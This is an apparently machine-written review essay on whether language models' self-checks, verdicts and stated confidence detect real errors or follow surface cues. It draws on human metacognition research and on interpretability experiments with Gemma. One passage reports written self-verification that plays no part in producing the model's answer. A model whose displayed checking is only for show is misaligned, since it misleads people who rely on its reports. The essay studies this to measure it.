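# Does a language model's self-check reflect real error detection or learned surface cues?

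## What a self-check is and how it is scored

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. A self-check is any judgement a model makes about its own answer or reasoning. Many models now write "wait, let me verify" in the middle of a calculation, label a finished answer correct or incorrect, or give an answer a 90% chance of being correct. People may use these judgements to decide which answers to trust, so it matters whether a self-check responds to the error itself or to things that tend to occur alongside errors.

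Suppose a model adds 47 and 38, writes 85, and continues: "Let me check. 40 plus 30 is 70, 7 plus 8 is 15, and 70 plus 15 is 85. Correct." The model may have redone the sum and compared the two totals. Or it may have copied the 85 and written "correct" because many solutions in its training text follow "let me check" with "correct". The text would be the same either way. We could see the difference only if the model had first written a wrong total, such as 95. Redoing the sum would then give 85 and reveal the error, while repeating the learned pattern would produce "correct" again.

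In a related experiment, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*) altered numbers in the earlier steps of a model's reasoning, left the correct self-check that followed unchanged, and asked for the final answer. In one of their examples, the model follows the self-check and recovers the right answer, but in another it does not follow the self-check and gives a wrong answer. Even a correct written self-check may therefore play no part in producing the answer.

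Error detection means judging wrong answers differently from right ones because of what is wrong with them. The alternative is to guess from cues, which are any features of the question, the answer or the process of answering that help predict correctness. A surface cue, such as length, wording or matching digits, is one that a reader can pick up without working out whether the answer is right. Three competing views hold that models evaluate their finished answers, that their self-checks match surface patterns, and that they judge how hard the question is without evaluating the answer. Psychologists have an older, similar debate about whether people judge their confidence by accessing the memory directly or by inferring its strength from signs.

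### Three forms of self-check

A written recheck is a passage in a reasoning trace (the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer) that returns to an earlier result. It is corrective if it changes the result and confirmatory if it does not. Researchers often find rechecks by searching for stock phrases. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts an output as containing self-verification if it includes any phrase from a list that contains "wait", "hold on", "double-check" and "i forgot". The search matches these words whether or not the model is checking anything, so it would also count an answer to a story problem about passengers waiting for a train.

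A verdict is a judgement that an answer is correct or incorrect, usually given in reply to a separate prompt. The prompt can affect the verdict, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two wordings of the verification prompt on the same answers.

Stated confidence is the certainty a model reports in words ("I'm not sure") or numbers. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this explicit confidence and distinguish it from implicit confidence, which researchers measure from the model's internal probabilities. A common method called P(True) has elements of both. The researcher asks the model whether its answer is true and records the probability the model assigns to the word "true". This gives a graded score rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

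None of these judgements repairs anything. Correction, replacing a wrong answer with a right one, is a separate achievement, and Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured it separately in agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. They replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution, tested that solution with the task's official evaluator, and compared the result with what the agent's own check had concluded. A wrong solution then counts as a detected or a missed error, and a right one as a correct pass or a false alarm, with a further category for checks that never reached a result. Three rates follow:

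- error detection rate = Pr(check reports an error | solution is wrong)
- correct pass rate = Pr(check reports no error | solution is right)
- repair success rate = Pr(final solution is right | first solution was wrong and the check reported an error)

The detection rate averaged 61% and the repair rate 49% for ten agents on one benchmark of command-line tasks. A study that reports only whether answers improved after checking doesn't separate these two rates. Answers can also improve without any detection, because a model that solves every problem again will sometimes replace a wrong answer with a right one without judging either.

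### Scoring verdicts and confidence

Scoring a self-check takes two numbers: H, the share of right answers it accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers it accepts. H alone can't show whether the check detects errors, because a check that accepts every answer gets 100%. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models as judges of the steps in advanced mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, labelled the overwhelming majority of steps as correct, so it scored well on the correct ones, regardless of who wrote them.

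Signal-detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general inclination to accept. It supposes that every answer produces some amount of internal evidence of being right, that right answers produce more of it on average, and that the check accepts whatever lies above a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for right and for wrong answers, in units of their spread. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

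d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A check that accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1, and so does a check that accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. The first check is more lenient, with a c of about −0.5, compared with about +0.5 for the second. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in a related problem, deciding when to call a software tool. Two small open models had nearly equal accuracy, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples.

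The formula for d′ assumes bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide to scoring human confidence, warn that the assumption usually holds up well enough when people judge a stimulus but fails when they judge their own answers, so that a shift in bias can pass for a change in sensitivity. A measure without that assumption is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a researcher places the threshold at each level of confidence in turn and plots H against F. The area underneath equals the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, with half credit for ties:

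AUROC = Pr(right scores higher) + ½ Pr(tie)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a yes-or-no verdict the formula reduces to (1 + H − F)/2.

AUROC also has a weakness, because it tends to rise with skill at the task. Someone who answers at chance cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are right by luck. Fleming and Lau therefore favour meta-d′, the task sensitivity (d′) that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the answerer rated their confidence as well as theory allows. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives a measure of efficiency, with an ideal value of 1. But in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) point out that such measures typically need fixed response formats or an external judge of correctness, so they are hard to apply to open-ended answers.

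Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − mean confidence in bin|

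If a model reports 90% confidence on a hundred answers and 70 are right, the calibration gap for that bin is 20 points. Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% on every answer has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead reported 99% on each right answer and 98% on each wrong one, it would have a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration.

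### Signals inside the model

The simplest internal signal is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability a model gave to each word or other token it produced. It is 0 at a probability of 1, −0.11 at 0.9 and −0.69 at 0.5. Researchers usually average it over the tokens so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use an equivalent form, the n-th root of the product of n token probabilities. For tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.71. Researchers often liken a high value to fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to a person. But the mix of characters in an answer can also affect its score. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that five open reasoning models are on average more certain at digits, symbols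 and punctuation than at ordinary words.

A hidden state is the set of numbers inside a model at a given layer and word position. There are 2,048 of them in the small model that Kirin (2026) studied in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some property from them. To build one for correctness, a researcher collects answers, marks each right or wrong, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

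Pr(answer is right) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The test must use questions the probe has never met. Kirin reports that earlier results on the same model came out too high because related items had landed in both the training and the test data. Kirin also compares a probe to a stethoscope, which picks up sounds from outside the body. A successful probe shows that information about correctness is present in the hidden state, and leaves open whether the model uses it when it checks itself.

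Activation patching addresses that further question by copying an internal state from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example, in which an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one state with its saved counterpart, and measures how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. This is repeated for every layer and position of interest. To study self-checks, the experimenter might use a correct and an incorrect sum as the two prompts and measure the change in the model's verdict.

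According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, a change in the output means the copied state was sufficient to produce the other behaviour, and no change means the relevant information is elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda complicate this reading. If a behaviour requires two components to work together, restoring only one changes nothing. Copying a state from a failing run into a working one tests whether the state is necessary rather than sufficient, and the two tests can give different results. Most importantly, patching traces any difference between the two prompts. If the correct sum repeats the digits of its recheck and the incorrect one does not, a patch that flips the verdict may have carried only information about whether the digits match, not about arithmetic.

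### A check that never looks at the answer

Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, getting 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Its self-check, based only on the question, accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (all accepted) | 450 | 50 |
| Hard questions (all rejected) | 250 | 250 |
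| Total | 700 | 300 |

The check accepts 450 of the 700 right answers (64%) and 50 of the 300 wrong ones (17%), which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and an AUROC of about 0.74. If the check reported 90% confidence on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, its calibration error would be zero. It would also be useful, because keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%.

A self-check could score well above chance under any of the three views, since even a surface cue can be reliable. Accuracy alone therefore does not show which view is correct.

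The check in this example can't separate right answers from wrong ones when all the answers are to the same question. If a model answers a hard question ten times and gets five right, the check rejects all ten, every pair of answers ties, and AUROC is 0.5. Taubenfeld and colleagues built a similar example and proposed a score that measures the share of right-wrong pairs from the same question in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Zhou and colleagues use a version that gives half credit for ties and averages over questions. In real data from nine open models, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the best calibrated of four confidence methods was the worst at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

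Mixing easy and hard trials can also inflate measures of how well people judge their own accuracy. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives the example of an experiment in which half the images are invisible and half are plain. Viewers will be right 75% of the time and will easily tell when they are likely to be right. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed data from 31 people who had judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. Scores on five such measures were higher when the analysis used trials at all contrast levels instead of only each person's most frequent one.

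The most direct test of a model's self-check is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. When there are too few repeated answers, researchers can compare answers to questions of equal difficulty, as *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does. Both comparisons rule out the question's difficulty as an explanation, but not cues in the answer itself. For example, a wrong answer may be longer than a right one or more hesitantly worded.

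Researchers can control for some of those cues by training a baseline predictor on surface features alone, such as length, log-probability and facts about the question, then measuring how much the self-check or probe improves its predictions. The improvement may still come from cues the baseline leaves out, and its size can depend heavily on which features are included. In one of Kirin's tests, on logic puzzles, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.15 over a baseline built on log-probabilities, but by only 0.05 once the baseline also included facts about the question.

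Researchers can compare a self-check with an outside observer, a second model that reads the same question and answer and can use more than surface cues to predict whether the answer is correct. If the observer predicts correctness just as well, the first model has shown no privileged knowledge, meaning information in its internal states that another model cannot recover. But a tie does not show that the self-check relies on surface cues, since both models may have redone the calculation and found the mistake.

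The remaining method is intervention, in which researchers change the internal signal and see whether the model's verdict changes with it. They can replace the signal with its value from another run (patching), or raise or lower it by adding a fixed set of numbers to the hidden state (steering). If the verdict changes accordingly, the signal helps produce the self-check. To show that the signal concerns the error, the experiment also needs pairs of answers that differ in correctness but have the same surface cues.

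## How people know they are right: direct access or inference

In an early test of self-checking, people judged whether they knew answers they couldn't recall. Someone who can't recall the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain, for example, may still feel sure of recognising it in a list. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, and Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, measured it in two experiments with 22 and 16 people. Participants tried to recall answers, judged whether they would recognise the ones they had missed, and then took a recognition test. Their judgements were fairly accurate, which raises the question of how people can tell that an answer is in memory when they can't retrieve it.

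### A monitor that reads memory

Hart proposed that people have a memory monitor that detects whether an item is in storage. Such a monitor would keep people from searching for things they never learned and from relearning things they already know. This is the direct-access view of confidence, in which people detect the presence or strength of the memory itself.

The direct-access view can seem circular, because the monitor appears to need the same knowledge that the person can't retrieve. The psychologist Asher Koriat rejects the view but defends it against this objection. In *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), he compares the monitor to a computer's file directory, which shows that a file exists without opening it. Checking and retrieving would then be separate processes, and one could work while the other fails. A person who wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia could still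 sense that the right answer is in memory.

On the inferential view, people lack this direct access and guess from cues. Hart's results fit both views, because a guess from reliable cues will also be fairly accurate. To tell the views apart, experimenters had to change either the cue or the knowledge while keeping the other the same.

### Familiar questions, fragments and quick answers

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people unfamiliar arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27 and repeated some of them many times. For each problem, people had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it, which is less time than retrieval takes. Choosing to retrieve earned more money, but only if the right answer followed quickly. People chose well overall. Some problems, however, paired familiar numbers with a different operation,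 so someone who had often seen 24 × 16 might see 24 # 16, where # stood for an invented operation that gave a different answer. People also felt they knew the answers to these altered problems. How often they had seen the parts of a problem predicted this feeling better than whether they knew the answer did.

A judgement based on the question can still be very good. In *Knowing we know before we know*, Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009) repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The 19 people in their main analysis told apart the problems they could and couldn't answer from memory with an average d′ of 2.17. Activity differed between the two kinds of trial as early as 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared. Paynter and colleagues interpret this early difference as reflecting how easily people perceive a familiar problem.

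Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, separately varied how familiar a cue was and how easily people could recall its answer. People learned pairs of words and later had to recall the second word when given the first. Some had produced the second word themselves during learning, and others had only read it. Half of the first words had also appeared earlier, in a task about how pleasant words are. In the first two experiments, producing the second word improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing, while seeing the first word earlier raised the feeling but did not improve recall. If the feeling were based on the strength of the memory, producing the second word should have raised it, and seeing the first word earlier should not have.

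Besides familiarity with the question, another possible cue is what comes to mind during the search for an answer, such as a first letter or a related name. According to Koriat's accessibility account, people feel that they know the answer when many such fragments come to mind, or when they come easily, even if the fragments are wrong. Earlier studies had found that the feeling grows with the number of correct fragments. Koriat objected that this explains little, because it assumes that people can already tell correct fragments from wrong ones.

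Koriat therefore counted both. Thirty students saw a string of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second, spent 18 seconds on a distracting task, and then reported as many letters as they could. They could report fewer than four, and they lost all their points for a string if any letter was wrong. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of picking out the string from eight options.

The average rating rose from 18 among students who reported no letters to 88 among those who reported four. Wrong letters contributed to this rise. When Koriat compared reports with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons, although students who gave reports with more wrong letters were generally less likely to recognise the string. Two students each reported all four letters of the previous string by mistake, and their ratings averaged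 90.

The ratings still predicted recognition well overall, because 88.8% of the letters the students reported were correct. The students could make good predictions from how much came to mind, without being able to tell which letters were right.

Familiarity and accessibility can also both contribute to the feeling of knowing. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity with the question affects this feeling first. If the question is familiar enough, people search their memory, and what they find also affects the feeling.

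A third cue, retrieval fluency, is the ease with which a complete answer comes to mind. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1993 experiment in which Kelley and Lindsay showed people possible answers before a general-knowledge test. Having seen an answer made people give it faster and with more confidence, whether it was right or wrong.

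Ease is often a good guide outside such experiments. Gustafsson and colleagues showed 56 people a film of an assault and interviewed them immediately and again two weeks later. In both interviews, pauses and hedges such as "maybe" were more common in wrong statements than in right ones. But half of the witnesses wrote down their memories several times between the interviews, and this made them more confident in wrong memories.

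Koriat brought many such cues into one framework in 1997, known as cue utilization. It concerns judgements of learning, in which people predict whether they will remember something later. Wei, Soderstrom and Meade (2025), in *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, explain its categories:

- Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as how closely two words in a pair are related.
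- Extrinsic cues are the conditions and methods of study, such as how many times someone has gone over the material.
- Mnemonic cues come from the person's own experience of learning and remembering, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

People interpret intrinsic and extrinsic cues using their beliefs about how memory works, and those beliefs can be wrong. For example, people expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, but size usually makes little difference. They also give too little weight to practice. In one of Koriat's experiments, repeated study raised the share of items people remembered from 55% to 85%, while their predictions rose only from 50% to 65%. Mnemonic cues affect confidence more directly, through feelings rather than beliefs, and tend to predict memory better.

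### Questions with popular wrong answers

Right answers usually feel easier and more familiar than wrong ones, so people who rely on those feelings will often seem to have direct access to whether they are right. Questions that most people get wrong are therefore a useful test. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) describes the puzzle that led Koriat to such questions. In a 1975 study, people matched foreign words with their English meanings, deciding, for example, whether "chou" or "mei" means "beautiful" and which means "ugly". They were right 58.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and their accuracy rose with confidence, from 54% at the lowest rating to 66% at the highest. Some of the words came from languages the participants had never heard of, so they had no memory of those translations to draw on.

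In 1976 Koriat repeated the experiment with many pairs for which most people prefer the wrong translation. For those pairs, people were more confident when they were wrong. The 2008 study found the same pattern in two-choice general-knowledge questions. People who chose the majority answer were more confident than those who chose the other one, whether the majority was right or wrong.

Suppose that 80 people out of 100 say Sydney is the capital of Australia and 20 say Canberra. Koriat's results suggest that the 80 will be more confident on average, even though they are wrong. They don't need to know how anyone else answered. Koriat found that people reach popular answers faster, and that the same person chooses them more consistently when asked again. Either cue could make a popular answer feel right.

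Koriat (2012) proposes in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* that a question brings to mind a sample of considerations, and that confidence depends on how consistently they support the chosen answer. In effect, people estimate how likely they would be to choose the same answer again from a new sample. If most of the considerations that people share about a question are misleading, they will tend to choose the wrong answer and feel sure of it.

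Koriat (2011) found that confidence follows the popular choice when people compare things they can see, as it does when they answer general-knowledge questions. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) covers 16 experiments from several fields. Higher confidence went with being right on questions that most people got right, and consistently went with being wrong on questions that most people got wrong.

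These results are strong evidence against a monitor that detects the right answer, but weaker evidence against one that measures only how strong a memory is. Someone who has often seen Sydney mentioned alongside Australia may associate the two strongly, and an accurate measure of that strength would produce a confident error. The word-matching studies and Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiments are harder to explain this way. In the former, people had never learned the translations, and in the latter, people had better memory for an answer without a stronger feeling of knowing it.

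### The case for direct access

Wei and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies that are consistent with direct access but do not rule out inference. In these studies, the regions active when people retrieved a memory were also active when they judged their learning. We would expect this overlap if people judge their learning by accessing the memory directly, but also if they try to retrieve the answer and infer how well they have learned it from what comes to mind.

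Another argument relies on words that people can't recall but feel close to recalling. Connor, Balota and Neely (1992), in *On the Relation Between Feeling of Knowing and Lexical Decision*, replicated Yaniv and Meyer's finding that people are later better at recognising these words, and at judging that they are real words, than they are with words that feel out of reach. One explanation is that the missing word remains partly active in memory and that the feeling comes from detecting this activity. Connor and colleagues consider familiarity with the topic as another explanation. Someone who knows a lot about sailing might feel close to recalling a sailing term and also identify it quickly, without having detected that particular word in memory.

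Accurate confidence is weak evidence for direct access, because inference can be accurate too. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) describes a meta-analysis in which judgements of learning correlated at 0.42 with later performance when people made them immediately after study, and at 0.75 when they waited. The usual explanation is that, after a delay, people try to recall the answer and see whether they succeed, which is a better cue than how easy the material seemed at the time. Fraundorf and colleagues also describe experiments in which people could decline to answer general-knowledge questions. When the experimenters later made them answer, they did much worse on the questions they had skipped.

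People also seem to get better at using cues. *The role of metacognitive experience* (Kolloff, Ger and Roebers, 2025) cites a study in which children were more confident in answers they gave quickly. Over the following year, eight-year-olds came to rely on speed about as much as ten-year-olds did. If people had direct access to their memory's accuracy, they would not obviously need this kind of practice.

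People can infer that they are right from private information. An observer may see that someone answered quickly but cannot feel how easily the answer came. People can therefore have privileged knowledge of their own memory without direct access to it, so predicting their own accuracy better than an observer does would not show whether they use direct access or inference.

### Noticing one's own slips

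The judgements so far have ranged from a guess to near certainty, but people can also realise that they have just made a mistake, for example when they press the wrong key. *Self-evaluation of decision-making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) cites Rabbitt's 1966 work showing that people rapidly signal their own errors in simple laboratory tasks. Later studies found a brain signal, the error-related negativity, that appears around the time of a wrong response. Response speed would be a poor cue for such errors, since a slip can be as fast as a correct response.

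The process that evaluates a response may be partly separate from the process that produces it. Schwartz and Cleary (2025) make a similar argument about memory in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, where they criticise research on confidence for assuming that the process that produces an answer also produces the experience of being sure of it.

Fleming and Daw turn this idea into a mathematical model of a choice between two options, such as whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. Its variables are:

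- d, the truth, which is +1 or −1
- X_act, the internal signal that determines the choice
- a, the choice, which is +1 if X_act is above zero and −1 otherwise
- X_conf, the internal signal that the person uses to evaluate the choice
- z, confidence, the probability that a = d given X_conf and a

Both signals are noisy and tend towards the truth. Their noise has standard deviations σ_act and σ_conf, and ρ is the correlation between them.

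First-order confidence uses the same signal for the choice and its evaluation, so X_conf = X_act. If both options are equally likely in advance and the signal has a mean of d and a variance of 1, then

z = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_act|))

A signal of +1 leads to the choice +1 with 88% confidence. As the signal approaches zero, confidence falls to 50% but no lower, because the person would have chosen −1 if the signal had favoured it. First-order confidence can therefore indicate that a choice was a guess, but not that it was probably wrong.

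Second-order confidence uses a partly separate signal. Suppose that X_act and X_conf are independent (ρ = 0), each with a mean of d and a variance of 1. The person has chosen +1, but the evaluation signal is −1.5. Confidence in the choice follows from two pieces of evidence:

1. The evaluation signal favours −1. A value of −1.5 is only e^(−3), or about 0.05, times as likely if the truth is +1 as it is if the truth is −1.
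2. The choice favours +1. A person chooses +1 about 84% of the time when the truth is +1 and 16% of the time when it is −1, a ratio of about 5.3.

Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 0.26 to 1 that the choice was right, and so

z = 0.26 / (1 + 0.26) ≈ 0.21

The person now thinks the choice was probably wrong. Confidence in +1 would have been only 0.05 based on the evaluation signal alone. The actual confidence is higher because the choice is evidence about the signal that produced it, which isn't available to the evaluation. Fleming and Daw point out that the calculation is the same as for judging someone else's choice.

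With these settings, confidence falls below 0.5 on about 57% of wrong choices and 3% of right ones. The person therefore detects more than half of the errors, although the evaluation signal is no more precise than the choice signal. The evaluation signal helps because its noise is independent. As the correlation between the signals rises, the evaluation increasingly repeats the errors in the choice. When the signals are identical, the model becomes first-order and detects no errors.

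Someone could detect an error without having a separate evaluation signal. Fleming and Daw also consider a model in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice and adds to the original signal. If the signal was +0.5 at the time of the choice and another −2 arrived afterwards, the total would be −1.5, and confidence in +1 would fall to about 0.05. This could happen when people respond too early and then finish processing what they saw.

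The two models differ on whether choosing affects confidence. If evidence just adds up, the total already contains everything the choice could reveal. In the second-order model, the choice is new information, so people should separate their right and wrong answers better if they rate their confidence after choosing. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people saw a word and decided whether it solved an anagram they had studied. Their confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong decisions better when they decided before rating. The second-order model also predicts a change in average confidence, but the difference in the experiment was not statistically significant.

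Second-order confidence is still a form of inference. It depends on what people believe about the noise in their own signals, so mistaken beliefs can make them overconfident or underconfident. In a later article, Fleming argues more generally that confidence can diverge from performance because people judge their decisions using a model of their own minds, and that model may be inaccurate.

### From people to language models

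The experimental methods carry over to language models more easily than the psychological explanations do. Researchers can make a question familiar without giving the model the answer, or make a wrong answer easier to produce, and see whether the model's stated confidence rises. They can also test the model on questions whose most common answer is wrong. If the model is most confident when it gives that answer, a good overall AUROC may only mean that the most common answer was right on most of the other questions.

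Log-probability is only an analogue of felt ease, an experience that researchers study in people through response times, pauses and ratings. A log-probability can be high just because a phrase is common or the format is predictable. A standard language model also does roughly the same amount of computation for an obvious word as for a doubtful one, so the computation for a single word has no direct counterpart to a person's hesitation. The model also may not use its log-probabilities when it states its confidence, just as it may not use information that a probe finds.

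The 0.5 limit on first-order confidence applies only when a person chooses between two options and always picks the one that the signal favours. With three options, a model could give its best answer a probability of 0.4 without having detected any error. Language models also often choose words at random according to their probabilities, so a model may write "no" when it gave "yes" a probability of 0.7. Its confidence in "no" would then be 0.3, even though the same probabilities produced both the answer and the confidence. A low confidence rating therefore does not by itself show second-order evaluation.

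Researchers have applied the second-order model to language models, which can reread an answer after writing it. But the mathematics requires only that the evaluation signal tends towards the truth, whatever its source. A language model might get a signal of −1.5 by redoing a sum and finding a different total, or by noticing that the answer has fewer digits than most answers to such sums. If the two signals were equally reliable, confidence would be 0.21 in both cases.

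## The case that models evaluate their finished answers

A language model that rereads its finished answer could have the partly independent signal that Fleming and Daw's second-order model requires. The strongest evidence that some models have this signal comes from a series of 2026 studies by a Google DeepMind team led by Dharshan Kumaran. The team argues that a model assesses how well its answer fits the question before anyone asks for a judgement, and that this assessment later shapes its stated confidence and its verdicts. Most of the experiments on internal mechanisms use Gemma 3 27B, one of Google DeepMind's own open models.

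### How Gemma arrives at a confidence rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, showed Gemma general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, together with the short answers it had given earlier. After each answer, the prompt had a line break and then an instruction to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

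Gemma might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and retrieve it later. The line break after the answer is a good place to look for a stored result, because the hidden state there can depend on the question and answer but not on the instructions that follow.

The team used steering to test whether confidence is already present at the line break. They averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated very high, did the same for 25 it had rated very low, and subtracted the second average from the first. All 50 answers were right, so the difference reflected confidence rather than correctness. Adding it to the hidden state at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final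 colon, where Gemma produces the rating, had its strongest effect later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. These results count against the idea that Gemma forms its confidence only on request. The team also checked that the answers contained no hedges such as "maybe", so hesitant wording can't explain the effect.

Steering shows that a signal can change the rating, but not that it normally does. In the patching experiment, the team replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, which cut the ratings of confident answers to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at the line break alone. At layer 25 this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none. The line break's hidden state therefore holds enough information to recover part of the rating even when the answer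 is missing.

The team tested whether that information was simply a copy of the answer by taking the hidden state at the line break for one question and inserting it into another of similar length. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence one. Swaps between answers with the same confidence did not produce these shifts. If the state held only a copy of the answer, every swap should have disrupted the rating by about the same amount, whatever the confidence. The swaps do not rule out a signal about the question, because each state came from a different question, and one that encoded only that the question was hard would also have lowered the rating.

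The last experiment traced the route by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws information from earlier positions in the text. It used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9:

- Preventing the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Gemma was therefore not assessing the answer afresh at that point.
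- Preventing the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36.
- Preventing the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28.

The order of the layers fits the proposed sequence, in which Gemma gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it to produce a rating. But about four in five ratings stayed the same with each block in place, so this is probably not the only route. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the direct link between the line break and the colon made no difference. Kumaran and colleagues suggest the signal travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between.

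The experiments show that Gemma assesses an answer before it reaches a request for a rating, but they do not quite show that it does so while answering. A model computes the same hidden states when reading text as when writing it only if the preceding text is also the same. Gemma had originally answered under a different prompt, and the new prompt began by introducing the answer as one Gemma had "previously provided".

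### More than log-probability

If stated confidence reflected how readily the model produced the answer, log-probabilities should predict it well. Kumaran and colleagues tested six measures: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the log-probabilities of its first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%.

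The team also intervened at the position just before the answer, where the model selects its first token. Steering, patching and erasing the hidden state there did not change the ratings, which supports a second-order account.

The comparison between 10% and 38% is uneven because the log-probability measures were six numbers, whereas each hidden state in Gemma contains 5,376. The hidden states may encode the topic, the type of answer or how familiar the question is, and any of these could help predict a rating. Log-probability is also an imperfect measure of a model's confidence in an answer, because the model splits its probability among different wordings of that answer.

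The extra information did not make the ratings more accurate. The mean log-probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

The team found the same stored signal with ratings from 0 to 100, on mathematics problems and exam questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller open model. On the exam questions, the swaps mostly worked for raising low confidence, not for lowering high confidence. The team also tested Magistral Small 24B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swapping at the line break after its final answer changed its ratings, but erasing the state there did not, apparently because the reasoning trace held similar information.

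Even Magistral had to give its rating without further reasoning. The experiments therefore tested silent judgements rather than written rechecks, in which a model could redo a calculation. Kumaran and colleagues argue that silent signals must also prompt a reasoning model to reconsider, but these experiments did not test that.

### Flagging and revising wrong answers

A model can report low confidence in an answer without judging it wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested that judgment directly. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, judged it correct or incorrect with a single letter, and gave a final answer. Gemma always chose its most probable token, so random variation between attempts cannot explain any improvement.

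Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It accepted 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. The resulting d′ of 1.67 shows some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the c of −1.34 shows a strong bias toward accepting both. Gemma flagged 540 of 1,764 wrong answers and only about 100 right ones, so the answers it flagged were usually wrong. Its acceptance of an answer was much less informative, because about 81% of the answers it accepted were right, not far above the 75.5% for all answers.

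After revision, accuracy rose to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. In both groups, only about a third of the changes produced a right answer, so detecting an error mainly affected whether Gemma changed its answer and had little to do with whether the new answer was right.

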